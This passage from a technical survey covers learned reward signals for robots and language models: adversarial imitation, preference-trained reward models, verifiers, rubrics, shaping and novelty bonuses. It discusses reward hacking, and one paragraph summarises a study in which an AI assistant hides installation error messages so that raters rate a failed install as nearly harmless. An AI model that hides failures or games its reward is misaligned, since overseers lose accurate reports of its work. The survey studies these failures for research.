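The two h terms have the same form as the additions that leave the best policy unchanged, so they can absorb the sink bonus and anything like it. The remaining term, g, depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if, among other conditions, the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state.

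They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, shrank and disabled its two front legs, and trained a new policy on the learned g. The robot turned round and crawled forward on its hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, while the policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −59 and did not move forward. AIRL therefore recovered enough of the reward to be useful, but far from all of it. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score. On a running task where the body did not change, the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

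### Optimal transport without an adversary

The Wasserstein distance can be used without a discriminator, because its original (primal) form requires only a transport plan, rather than the score function that the dual form has to keep re-learning during training. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) builds that plan greedily. At each step, the method (PWIL) matches the robot's state and action with the nearest expert pair that it has not yet used up, and gives a reward that decreases as the distance between them grows.

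Greedy matching can miss the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose the expert stood at positions 0 and 3 on a line, and the robot visits 2 and then 5. Greedy matching pairs 2 with 3 and then has to pair 5 with 0, for a total distance of 6. The best plan pairs 2 with 0 and 5 with 3, for a total of 4. But finding the best plan requires the whole trajectory, while greedy matching gives a reward at every step. The greedy total is also an upper bound on the smallest total, so reducing it limits how large the smallest total can be.

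PWIL used one demonstration to teach the simulated humanoid to run, with an average score above 7,000 (a score of 5,000 corresponds to standing). Kostrikov and colleagues' adversarial method did poorly on this task even after an exhaustive search over its settings. Across six tasks, PWIL's final performance was better on four, equal on one and worse on one, though the adversarial method learned faster on three. PWIL's drawback is that a person has to choose how to measure the distance between states, as with the behaviour embeddings of the previous section. Dadashi and colleagues used ordinary distance between joint readings, with each reading rescaled by how much it varied in the demonstrations. For camera images, they had to learn a distance first.

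### Irrelevant differences

Training rewards a discriminator for using any difference between the two sets of data, even one unrelated to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used 100 human demonstrations and camera images to train a simulated arm to lift a red block. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200, but only about 30 when they added two other blocks that the arm could ignore. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It rated those demonstrations close to 1, but rated 25 new demonstrations collected the same way below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them.

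This gets worse as the policy improves. Early on, the expert lifts the block and the robot doesn't, so lifting is a good clue. Once both lift it, only irrelevant clues are left. Żołna and colleagues therefore penalise the discriminator for telling the expert from the robot in the first ten frames of each attempt, where any difference must be irrelevant because nothing has happened yet. This raised the score with the extra blocks to about 180, but only when they also randomly distorted the images during training. Without the distortions, the score was about 10.

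### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a robot can collect more of it by taking longer. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from A to B and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. With the best discriminator, each step from A to B earns 0.69, the step to the goal earns 1.10 and the step back earns nothing. The detour earns 2.48 in total, more than the 1.79 for the expert's route. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same survival bias for an ideal discriminator that rewards only the expert's exact action, so a more accurate discriminator would not remove it.

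The reward log D is always negative and has the opposite effect. A robot that loses points at every step can lose fewer by ending the episode early, for instance by falling over.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input. With the positive reward, a simulated hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than cloning, without using any demonstrations. Hopping episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant reward for each step already encourages it to stay upright. Some of the success of adversarial imitation on such benchmarks may therefore come from the sign of the reward and not from the demonstrations. They fix this by having the discriminator also score the state after the episode ends, instead of setting its reward to zero. On two robot-arm tasks with 600 human demonstrations, the positive reward failed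 completely without this fix, and their full method learned both.

Another weakness of most of these benchmarks is that the "expert" is itself a trained policy. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices, and found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

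### Legged and humanoid robots

Robotics researchers often use a discriminator to score style and a separate reward for the task. Adversarial motion priors (AMP) use a discriminator that compares the robot's motion with recordings of people, and combine its output with a task reward, such as one for walking at the right speed. Without the discriminator, a robot may well reach the right speed with a gait that looks unnatural. *RuN* (2025), on natural humanoid walking, traces the method from animated characters to real humanoids. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) applies it to humanoids in costume, and *PDM* (2026) develops adversarial imitation further for legged robots.

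In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the discriminator compare momentum, contact forces and the motion of the centre of mass over short windows of time, instead of the body positions and movements that AMP uses. They computed the demonstrations by trajectory optimisation. The push that a humanoid could withstand 80% of the time was 16.7% stronger than with AMP, and the humanoid recovered in 47.9% less time, probably because body positions alone give little information about balance.

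### Language models

Companies that sell access to a language model usually provide its text but not its token probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such text as demonstrations. They collected answers to about 200,000 prompts from a teacher model, GPT-5-Chat. A discriminator, itself a language model, learned to score the teacher's answer above the student's for the same prompt, and the student trained on those scores with GRPO. GPT-4o graded the results. A student with 14 billion parameters improved from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers and 51.7 for the teacher. The gains are small and depend on the discriminator's initial training. Without it, the score of a student half that size dropped from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the result of fine-tuning.

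Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied the idea to reasoning. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic reasons about the policy's answer and an expert's, then either identifies one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns full reward when the critic picks wrongly and partial reward for a tie.

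| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuned on expert answers | RARO | RL with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The comparison with an expert answer matters because the accuracy of a critic given one answer at a time falls towards chance as the policy's answers become more like the expert's. Its outputs are then mostly noise, which Cai and colleagues found made training unstable.

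Other methods score the reasoning itself. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a discriminator on short slices of reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to infer a reward for the reasoning process from experts' written reasoning.

### A scorer that moves with the policy

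An adversarial scorer, or discriminator, keeps training while the policy does, so a trick that raises the policy's reward at first can later lower it. Suppose long answers score well, and the policy starts to write them ten times as often as the teacher. The best discriminator then gives such answers a 1/11 probability of coming from the teacher.

Ye and colleagues tested this by freezing the discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. They found no sign of this over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. However, they also required an acceptable response length when choosing which version of each student to report, so they weren't relying on the discriminator alone. Engineers can also update an ordinary reward model during training, but that requires new labels. Updating a discriminator doesn't,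 because engineers always know which answers came from the policy.

A scorer that is updated during training can also forget. If a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator gets only refusals from the student, and after a while invented facts may score well again. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier students. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over Ye and colleagues' method. In one run, it also reduced the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance from six to one. RARO keeps old answers too. Without them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

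Even with such repairs, two models that train against each other are hard to keep in balance. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation methods under the same conditions, and their main advice was to consider the non-adversarial ones.

The other drawback is that the policy's performance is limited to roughly the demonstrator's, since the signal vanishes when the policy matches the expert. Żołna and colleagues' robot arm did outperform the people who had demonstrated the task, probably because an always-positive reward adds up to more for a robot that reaches the expert's final states sooner. But the discriminator's objective doesn't reward a poem for being better than the expert's. AIRL offers a way past this limit, because an engineer can keep optimising the reward it recovers after the policy has learned all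 it can from the demonstrations. That reward is then fixed, though, so it no longer adapts when the policy exploits its flaws.

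## How can a score be learned from comparisons, rubrics or a model's judgement?

Learning a score from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. Most people can't do a backflip, but they can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a scorer on such comparisons, and OpenAI later used the same method on language models.

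Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game. For each pair, the person picked the better clip, called a tie, or said that they couldn't compare the two. A neural network scored every step in a clip, and those scores were added to get the clip's total, S. Training adjusted the network until the difference between two totals predicted which clip the person would choose.

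### The Bradley-Terry model

The prediction uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The loss for one comparison is −log P(the clip the person chose).

Suppose the kitchen robot rinses a plate in the first clip, and the network scores the three steps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 1. In the second clip the robot waves the plate beside the tap, for a total of 0. The model gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first clip. If the person does, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap between the totals with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. The unexpected choice therefore changes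 the network almost three times as much. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and pulls the gap towards zero.

People sometimes press the wrong key. If the two options' scores differed by 10, one slip would produce a loss of 10 and a large, mistaken update. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. This limits the predicted probability to 95% and the loss from a slip to 3.0.

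The policy trained on the network's scores while people compared clips of its behaviour and the network kept learning from their answers. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

### What the first experiments showed

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to train a policy that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback produced a better policy than the game's own score did, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the policy never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

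However, the robot tasks were an easy test of whether people can convey a goal that they can't write down. The raters had written instructions, and those for the hopping robot were nearly a reward function in words. Raters were to prefer the clip where the robot's centre moved further right and to break ties by height. The backflip is better evidence, since it is hard to see how to write a reward for one. The hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it.

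The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and computing cost about $25. They preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because people compared clips more consistently than they marked them. On the robot tasks, a network that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so widely.

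### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used text instead of clips. Raters picked the best of four responses to the same prompt, so they didn't have to read a new prompt for every pair. The scorer was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output a single number. With 5,000 of these choices, the language model learned to continue stories in a given style. Raters preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description.

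Summarising was harder, and after training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters judged accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. If so, the scorer had learned this shortcut as well as the raters' preferences.

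OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the scorer's training set contained 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the scorer overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

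The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which limits any scorer's measured accuracy. If raters choose independently and with the same probabilities, even a perfect scorer would correctly predict one rater's choice at most 84% of the time.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some properties of a score stay unknown however many comparisons people make. One is a constant offset, because adding 5 to both totals leaves the gap between them unchanged. For a language model, each prompt can have its own offset, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. These offsets are harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but a response that scores 7 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 4 on another. For robots, comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's score. Such a constant can reward a robot for dragging out an episode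 or for ending it early, as the previous section explained. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because all their episodes had a fixed length.

Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the scale of a score. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that they reveal the size of every gap between scores if raters' mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and engineers know how sensitive raters are to a given gap. If the sensitivity is unknown, large gaps and careless raters produce the same choices as small gaps and careful raters. The scale matters under a KL penalty because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight.

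Raters who never make mistakes reveal even less, because their choices give only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a robot can leave a kitchen with a broken plate, with dirty dishes or spotless, and raters always rank these outcomes in that order, from worst to best. The scores 0, 1 and 10 fit their choices, and so do 0, 9 and 10. Now suppose the robot can either leave the dishes dirty or try a method that is equally likely to end in a spotless kitchen or a broken plate. It should try the method under the first set of scores (an average of 5 against 1) but not under the second (5 against 9). In theory, the mistakes of noisy raters reveal the size of each gap, but with a gap of 9 they pick the worse outcome only about once in 8,100 comparisons, so a normal dataset provides almost no information about the size of large gaps.

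A scorer also can't learn from comparisons about anything that raters don't see. The standard robot tasks penalise strong motor forces, which don't show up on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a more worrying case, in which an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 and an untouched computer 0. A rater who sees no error, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the computer is untouched, values the outcome at −0.1. Hiding the error therefore raises the rater's valuation of a failed installation from −1 to −0.1. More raters wouldn't help if they all saw the same screen.

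Lang and colleagues also asked whether engineers could correct for this if they knew exactly what raters believe about the parts they can't see. Sometimes that knowledge is enough to recover the true return up to a constant. In other cases, several returns fit the same choices, and the best policy for one can be very bad for another.

### Scorers trained on outcomes

For some tasks, a test can replace the rater. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a scorer for software agents, which are language models that fix bugs by reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. They collected agents' attempts at known bugs and labelled each attempt by whether the repaired program passed its tests. The scorer reads the whole attempt and predicts one token, YES or NO. Its score is

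P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number has a fixed meaning, because three quarters of the attempts that score 0.75 should pass. Whether they do depends heavily on the amount of training data. With 500 training examples, the average gap between the score and the real pass rate was 0.48, about seven times the gap with 100,000 examples. With fewer than 5,000 examples, choosing from more attempts could give worse results, because one bad attempt with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over better ones.

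The finished scorer needs no tests, so engineers can use it on bugs that have none. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using it to pick the best of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%. Adding its score to reinforcement learning gave a result three percentage points higher than training on test results alone. But the scorer inherits the tests' mistakes. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the bug.

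Reading every attempt a second time also takes a lot of compute. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this for an agent called DeepSWE-Preview. Writing 16 attempts at a problem took about 850,000 tokens, and checking them took more than a million. The paper's scorer instead uses the agent's hidden states, the internal numbers already computed while writing. It averages two scores for each attempt. One measures whether the hidden states lie closer to those from 1,383 successful attempts or 1,383 failed ones, and the other comes from a linear function trained on the same attempts. The scorer ranks attempts by this average, and only the top half goes on to further checks.

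This cut the resources needed for checking by 62%, and the final success rate was 60.1%, against 59.3% with the usual scorer. However, keeping a correct attempt is easy in this setting. When at least one of the 16 attempts was correct, the filter kept a correct one 97.7% of the time, but discarding half at random did so 93.2% of the time. Han and colleagues used the score only to choose among finished attempts. Training the agent on it would be riskier, because training changes the hidden states that the score depends on.

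Outcome labels can also come from formulas. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) scored 16,384 possible four-second drives for safety, progress and comfort in each traffic scene, then trained a network to predict those scores from camera images. The overall score multiplies the other terms by penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so a smooth ride can't make up for a crash.

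### Models that write a verdict

The reward models in the OpenAI work are discriminative, meaning they output a number directly. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and writes which is better. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic training loss as −log P(the correct label), where the label is the token A or B. Many recent versions write an analysis of both responses before the label. Engineers can change the standard for judging responses by rewriting the instructions, without collecting new comparisons.

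Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. A common choice is to have a model compare the response with a reference answer from the same policy, and to use the probability of the token that favours the response as the score. But once the model has written a paragraph arguing for one answer, the probability of the token for that answer is often close to 1, whether the answer is slightly better or far better.

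Wang and colleagues instead compare the responses in a group with each other and count wins. If the verdicts on four responses are consistent, the responses get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the verdicts form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, they collect each verdict several times and drop the one with the weakest majority. Counting wins avoids the extreme probabilities but, as with error-free raters, four consistently ranked responses always get the same scores, however close they are in quality. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 verdicts, so Wang and colleagues also offer a version that needs fewer, in which each response is compared with a few fixed answers. Generative models rank responses better than discriminative ones, though much of that advantage disappears when their probabilities serve as rewards in training.

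The same approach works for robots if the judge is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. An engineer gives it frames from the robot's camera and a description of the task, asks whether the robot succeeded, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This avoids writing a separate reward program for each task, but the model can assess only what the camera shows. People have the same difficulty when judging from video. Lang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which raters misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

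### Rubrics

A rubric splits a judgement into a list of criteria, usually written for one particular prompt. Each criterion has a weight *w*, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion with *g* = 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

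R = [Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w| over all criteria.

Suppose somebody who takes a blood thinner asks whether they can also take ibuprofen.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | +2 | No | 0 |
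| Tells the reader to stop taking the blood thinner | −6 | No | 6 |

The response earns 14 of 16 possible points, so R = 0.875. A blank response would get 6/16 = 0.375 for avoiding the dangerous advice. A response that met all four criteria, including the dangerous one, would get 10/16 = 0.625, which is higher than the blank response's score because a weighted sum lets points from other criteria offset the dangerous advice. The multiplied penalties in Li and colleagues' driving score are meant to prevent this.

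A rubric reward also depends on the verifier's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate verifiers on responses from a small language model to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each verdict with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
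| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

The two middle columns are for medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues call them false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since they and the agreement rate add up to 100% in each row. The share of panel-rejected criteria that a verifier accepts must therefore be higher than the false-positive figure in the table. If the panel had rejected half of all criteria, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B would have accepted 74% of the rejected ones.

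Every verifier tested gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit. This is the worse error for training, because a policy can learn to produce whatever earns undeserved credit. A model with a low score in this table can still be useful as a scorer. Shum and colleagues built their software scorer by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on labelled attempts.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the judges on a separate set of responses marked by medical and science experts, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so they were about equally accurate by the experts' marks. GPT-4o-mini scored only about four to six points lower. The 92% agreement therefore partly reflects a tendency for strong models to judge alike, including where they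 disagree with experts.

### Cost, range and sources of error

| Source of the score | Main cost | What it can express | Where errors come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Raters' time, before or during training | Anything raters can recognise | Disagreement, shortcuts, facts out of sight |
| Outcome labels | Working tests or a simulator for the training tasks | Whatever the tests check | Faulty tests, unfamiliar attempts |
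| Written verdicts | Several model calls for each group of responses | Anything that instructions can describe | The judge's mistakes, turning verdicts into numbers |
| Rubrics | Criteria for each prompt, then a verifier call per response | Only what the list includes | Missing criteria, undeserved credit |

A discriminative scorer takes little compute to run once people have supplied the comparisons, whereas a verifier has to process every response the policy generates during training. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used 12,519 prompts, 16 responses to each and five passes through the data, or about a million responses. They say this kind of computing load is partly why engineers often choose weak verifiers.

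Rubrics are the easiest to inspect, since anyone can read the criteria and see why a response lost points. That makes it easy to find a wrong criterion, but not a missing one. Comparisons can cover things that nobody thought to list, such as a patronising tone, but readers can't tell from the resulting score why a response lost points.

Engineers can also combine sources. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources together determine more than either does alone, provided each contains information that the other lacks. In Lang and colleagues' example, a test that tries to run the installed program would catch the failure that the rater can't see, and the rater could still judge whether the assistant's explanation was clear.

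## How can a learned score help when the task reward is sparse?

The kitchen robot almost never earns the reward of 1 for finishing a job, so it learns almost nothing from its attempts. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) proves that the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as rewards become sparser. An engineer can add a bonus for getting closer to the goal or for doing something new. If the robot succeeds now and then, the engineer can also try to work out which of its steps contributed to the success. These methods give the policy a reward at nearly every step, but they can let it earn reward without finishing the job.

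### A bonus for getting closer

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the danger with a bicycle on a row of squares. Suppose there are four squares, the bicycle starts on the leftmost, and the goal lies just beyond the rightmost. Each move gives −1 point, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. Going straight to the goal takes three moves at −1 and one at 100, for a total of 97.

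To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 points for each ordinary move to the right. The direct route now earns 106 points. But a move right now earns 2 points and a move back left loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point, and the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth repeatedly than by arriving.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that got a reward for reaching the ball, so it kept touching the ball and never tried to score.

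The engineer can fix this by penalising the bicycle for going back. Each square gets a number called its potential. The potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and 9 for the goal. Each move then earns the potential of the new square minus that of the old one, so a move left now incurs an extra penalty of 3 points.

| Route | Task reward | With 3 points per move right | With the potential |
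|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 1,000 loops first | −1,903 | 1,106 | −1,894 |

The potential adds 9 points to every route, so the direct one stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s and γ is again the discount, the bonus for a step from s to s′ is the same term that demonstrations leave undetermined:

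F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel because step 0 adds γΦ(s₁), step 1 subtracts it, and so on. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows. If the task ends, the engineer sets Φ to zero in every final state. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, which Skalse and colleagues give as the average potential of the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

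In the bicycle example, the goal has a potential of 9 instead of 0. This is harmless because the ride can end only at the goal, but it would matter if the ride could also end in a ditch with a potential of 20.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends only on the step, except one that rescales the task reward, will change the best policy in some environment. These bonuses are not all harmful, but an engineer who uses one needs to know more about the environment.

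The ideal potential Φ is the best return still achievable from each state. With it, the best action gives a shaped reward of zero on average and every worse action gives a negative one, so the policy gets immediate feedback. Knowing this function exactly would mean having already solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate, and its usefulness depends on its accuracy. In 2003, Wiewiora showed that for a simple learner with a table of values, adding a fixed potential is equivalent to starting the table at Φ.

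### When the potential keeps changing

A good Φ for a kitchen is hard to write by hand, so an engineer might train one alongside the policy. Because Φ then changes during training, the same state can have a potential of 4 when the robot arrives and 1 when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee still holds if the bonus subtracts, on leaving, the same value it added on arrival. If it subtracted 1 here instead of 4, the robot would gain 3 points just by entering and leaving the state.

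The proof covers potentials that never converge, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with random potentials. The guarantee is limited, since a random potential preserves the best policy but gives no useful guidance towards it. The progress bonus that failed in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment was also essentially a difference in potential.

Many algorithms save old steps and train on them again later, which can break the cancellation. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the terms no longer match if an engineer keeps the old value of Φ(s) but recomputes Φ(s′) with the latest scorer. Recomputing both restores the right form, but the policy then trains on a reward that changes with every scorer update. The engineer also has to set Φ to zero in final states, because a learned network will not output zero there by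 itself.

Most learned scores have no such guarantee. A reward model for a chatbot replaces the task reward, so there is no original best policy to preserve. Other scores are added to the task reward unchanged, like the 3 points for moving right. One method converts any reward into potential form, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later researchers showed that the conversion can itself change the best policy. They suggested shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training.

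The guarantee that the score won't change the best policy is also useful only if the task reward is right. A household that adds a score to stop its robot from throwing away a child's drawing wants the best policy to change.

### Rewarding novelty

A potential is useful to an engineer who has some idea of where the goal lies, but rewarding novelty requires no such idea. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, is the most extreme version because it ignores the task reward altogether. Each policy gets a behaviour embedding, such as its final position, and its score is the average distance from that embedding to its k nearest neighbours in an archive of earlier behaviours. Suppose k is 2 and earlier policies ended at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. A policy that ends at 5 scores (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, and one that ends at 1.5 scores 0.5. The algorithm makes altered copies of the high-scoring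 policies and repeats the process.

In a 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a maze where heading towards the exit leads into dead ends. Novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting for closeness to the exit found it in three. But a maze has a limited number of places to end up, whereas a humanoid robot can fall over in endless new ways, all of which pure novelty search would reward.

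NSR-ES (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), the forerunner of Behavior-Guided Evolution Strategies, therefore adds the task reward back. It keeps a small population of policies and picks one to update, favouring those whose behaviour is furthest from the archive. It then runs many copies of that policy with random changes to their parameters, and moves the policy towards copies with a high average of reward and novelty. In one test, a simulated humanoid earned reward for walking forward, but a three-sided enclosure blocked its way. A plain evolution strategy walked into the enclosure and stayed there, but NSR-ES learned to walk round it.

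Distances work badly for camera images, so another kind of bonus measures surprise. A network predicts the next image from the current one and the robot's action, and the prediction error is the bonus. The error should be large in a new room and shrink as the room becomes familiar, but it never shrinks for something random. If the kitchen has a television showing static, the robot can earn a bonus forever by watching it, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. In 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze, with an action that changed the channel, and the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

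Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published the same year, computes a bonus without predicting the future. A network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list from the same image. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for images like those it has trained on. A random event such as a coin toss no longer creates an error by itself, because both networks receive only the resulting image. A television that keeps showing new pictures could still distract the agent. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are many rooms apart, the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

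While they last, these bonuses can change which policy is best. One family of corrections that Bahrpeyma reviews subtracts the full bonus before the episode ends. The agent still gets the bonus when it explores, but its total return depends only on the task. On Montezuma's Revenge, the earlier corrections did no better than unshaped exploration, but the method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* kept the benefit of the novelty bonus. It adjusts the bonus so that an action that looks worse for the task can't look better overall. However, it relies on the agent's own estimates of which actions are worse, and those are poor when the agent has hardly ever seen a reward.

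### Learning skills before the task

A robot can also practise a range of behaviours first and look for the reward afterwards. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave a policy a randomly chosen skill number z at the start of each attempt and trained a discriminator to guess z from the states that the policy visited. The reward is

log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q is the discriminator's probability for the right skill and p is the probability of choosing that skill. With four equally likely skills, p is 0.25. A state that makes the discriminator 90% sure earns log(0.9/0.25) = 1.28, and one that leaves it guessing earns zero. The policy therefore learns to make its skills recognisable, and simulated robots learned to run and do flips without any task reward.

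However, the reward cannot exceed log 4 = 1.39, and four slightly different ways of standing still could reach that maximum. METRA avoids this by rewarding the distance that each skill covers.

A second policy can then search for the task reward by choosing among skills instead of single movements. Cho and Tran object that training the skills takes a lot of practice and that a robot that can only choose whole skills has less precise control. They also object to adding a novelty bonus to the task reward, because a large or changing bonus can drown out the reward for finishing the task.

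Their own method, IRPO, keeps the exploration reward separate from the task reward. It makes several copies of a base policy and trains each copy briefly on its own exploration reward. It then measures how well the copies do on the task and works backwards through their training to find how to change the base policy so that its copies would do better. Copies with a higher task reward get more weight. Suppose a policy is a single number, the task is best at 0, and exploration always moves a copy halfway towards −2. The base policy should then move to 2, because a copy that starts there ends at 0. The engineer finally uses the best copy, not the base policy.

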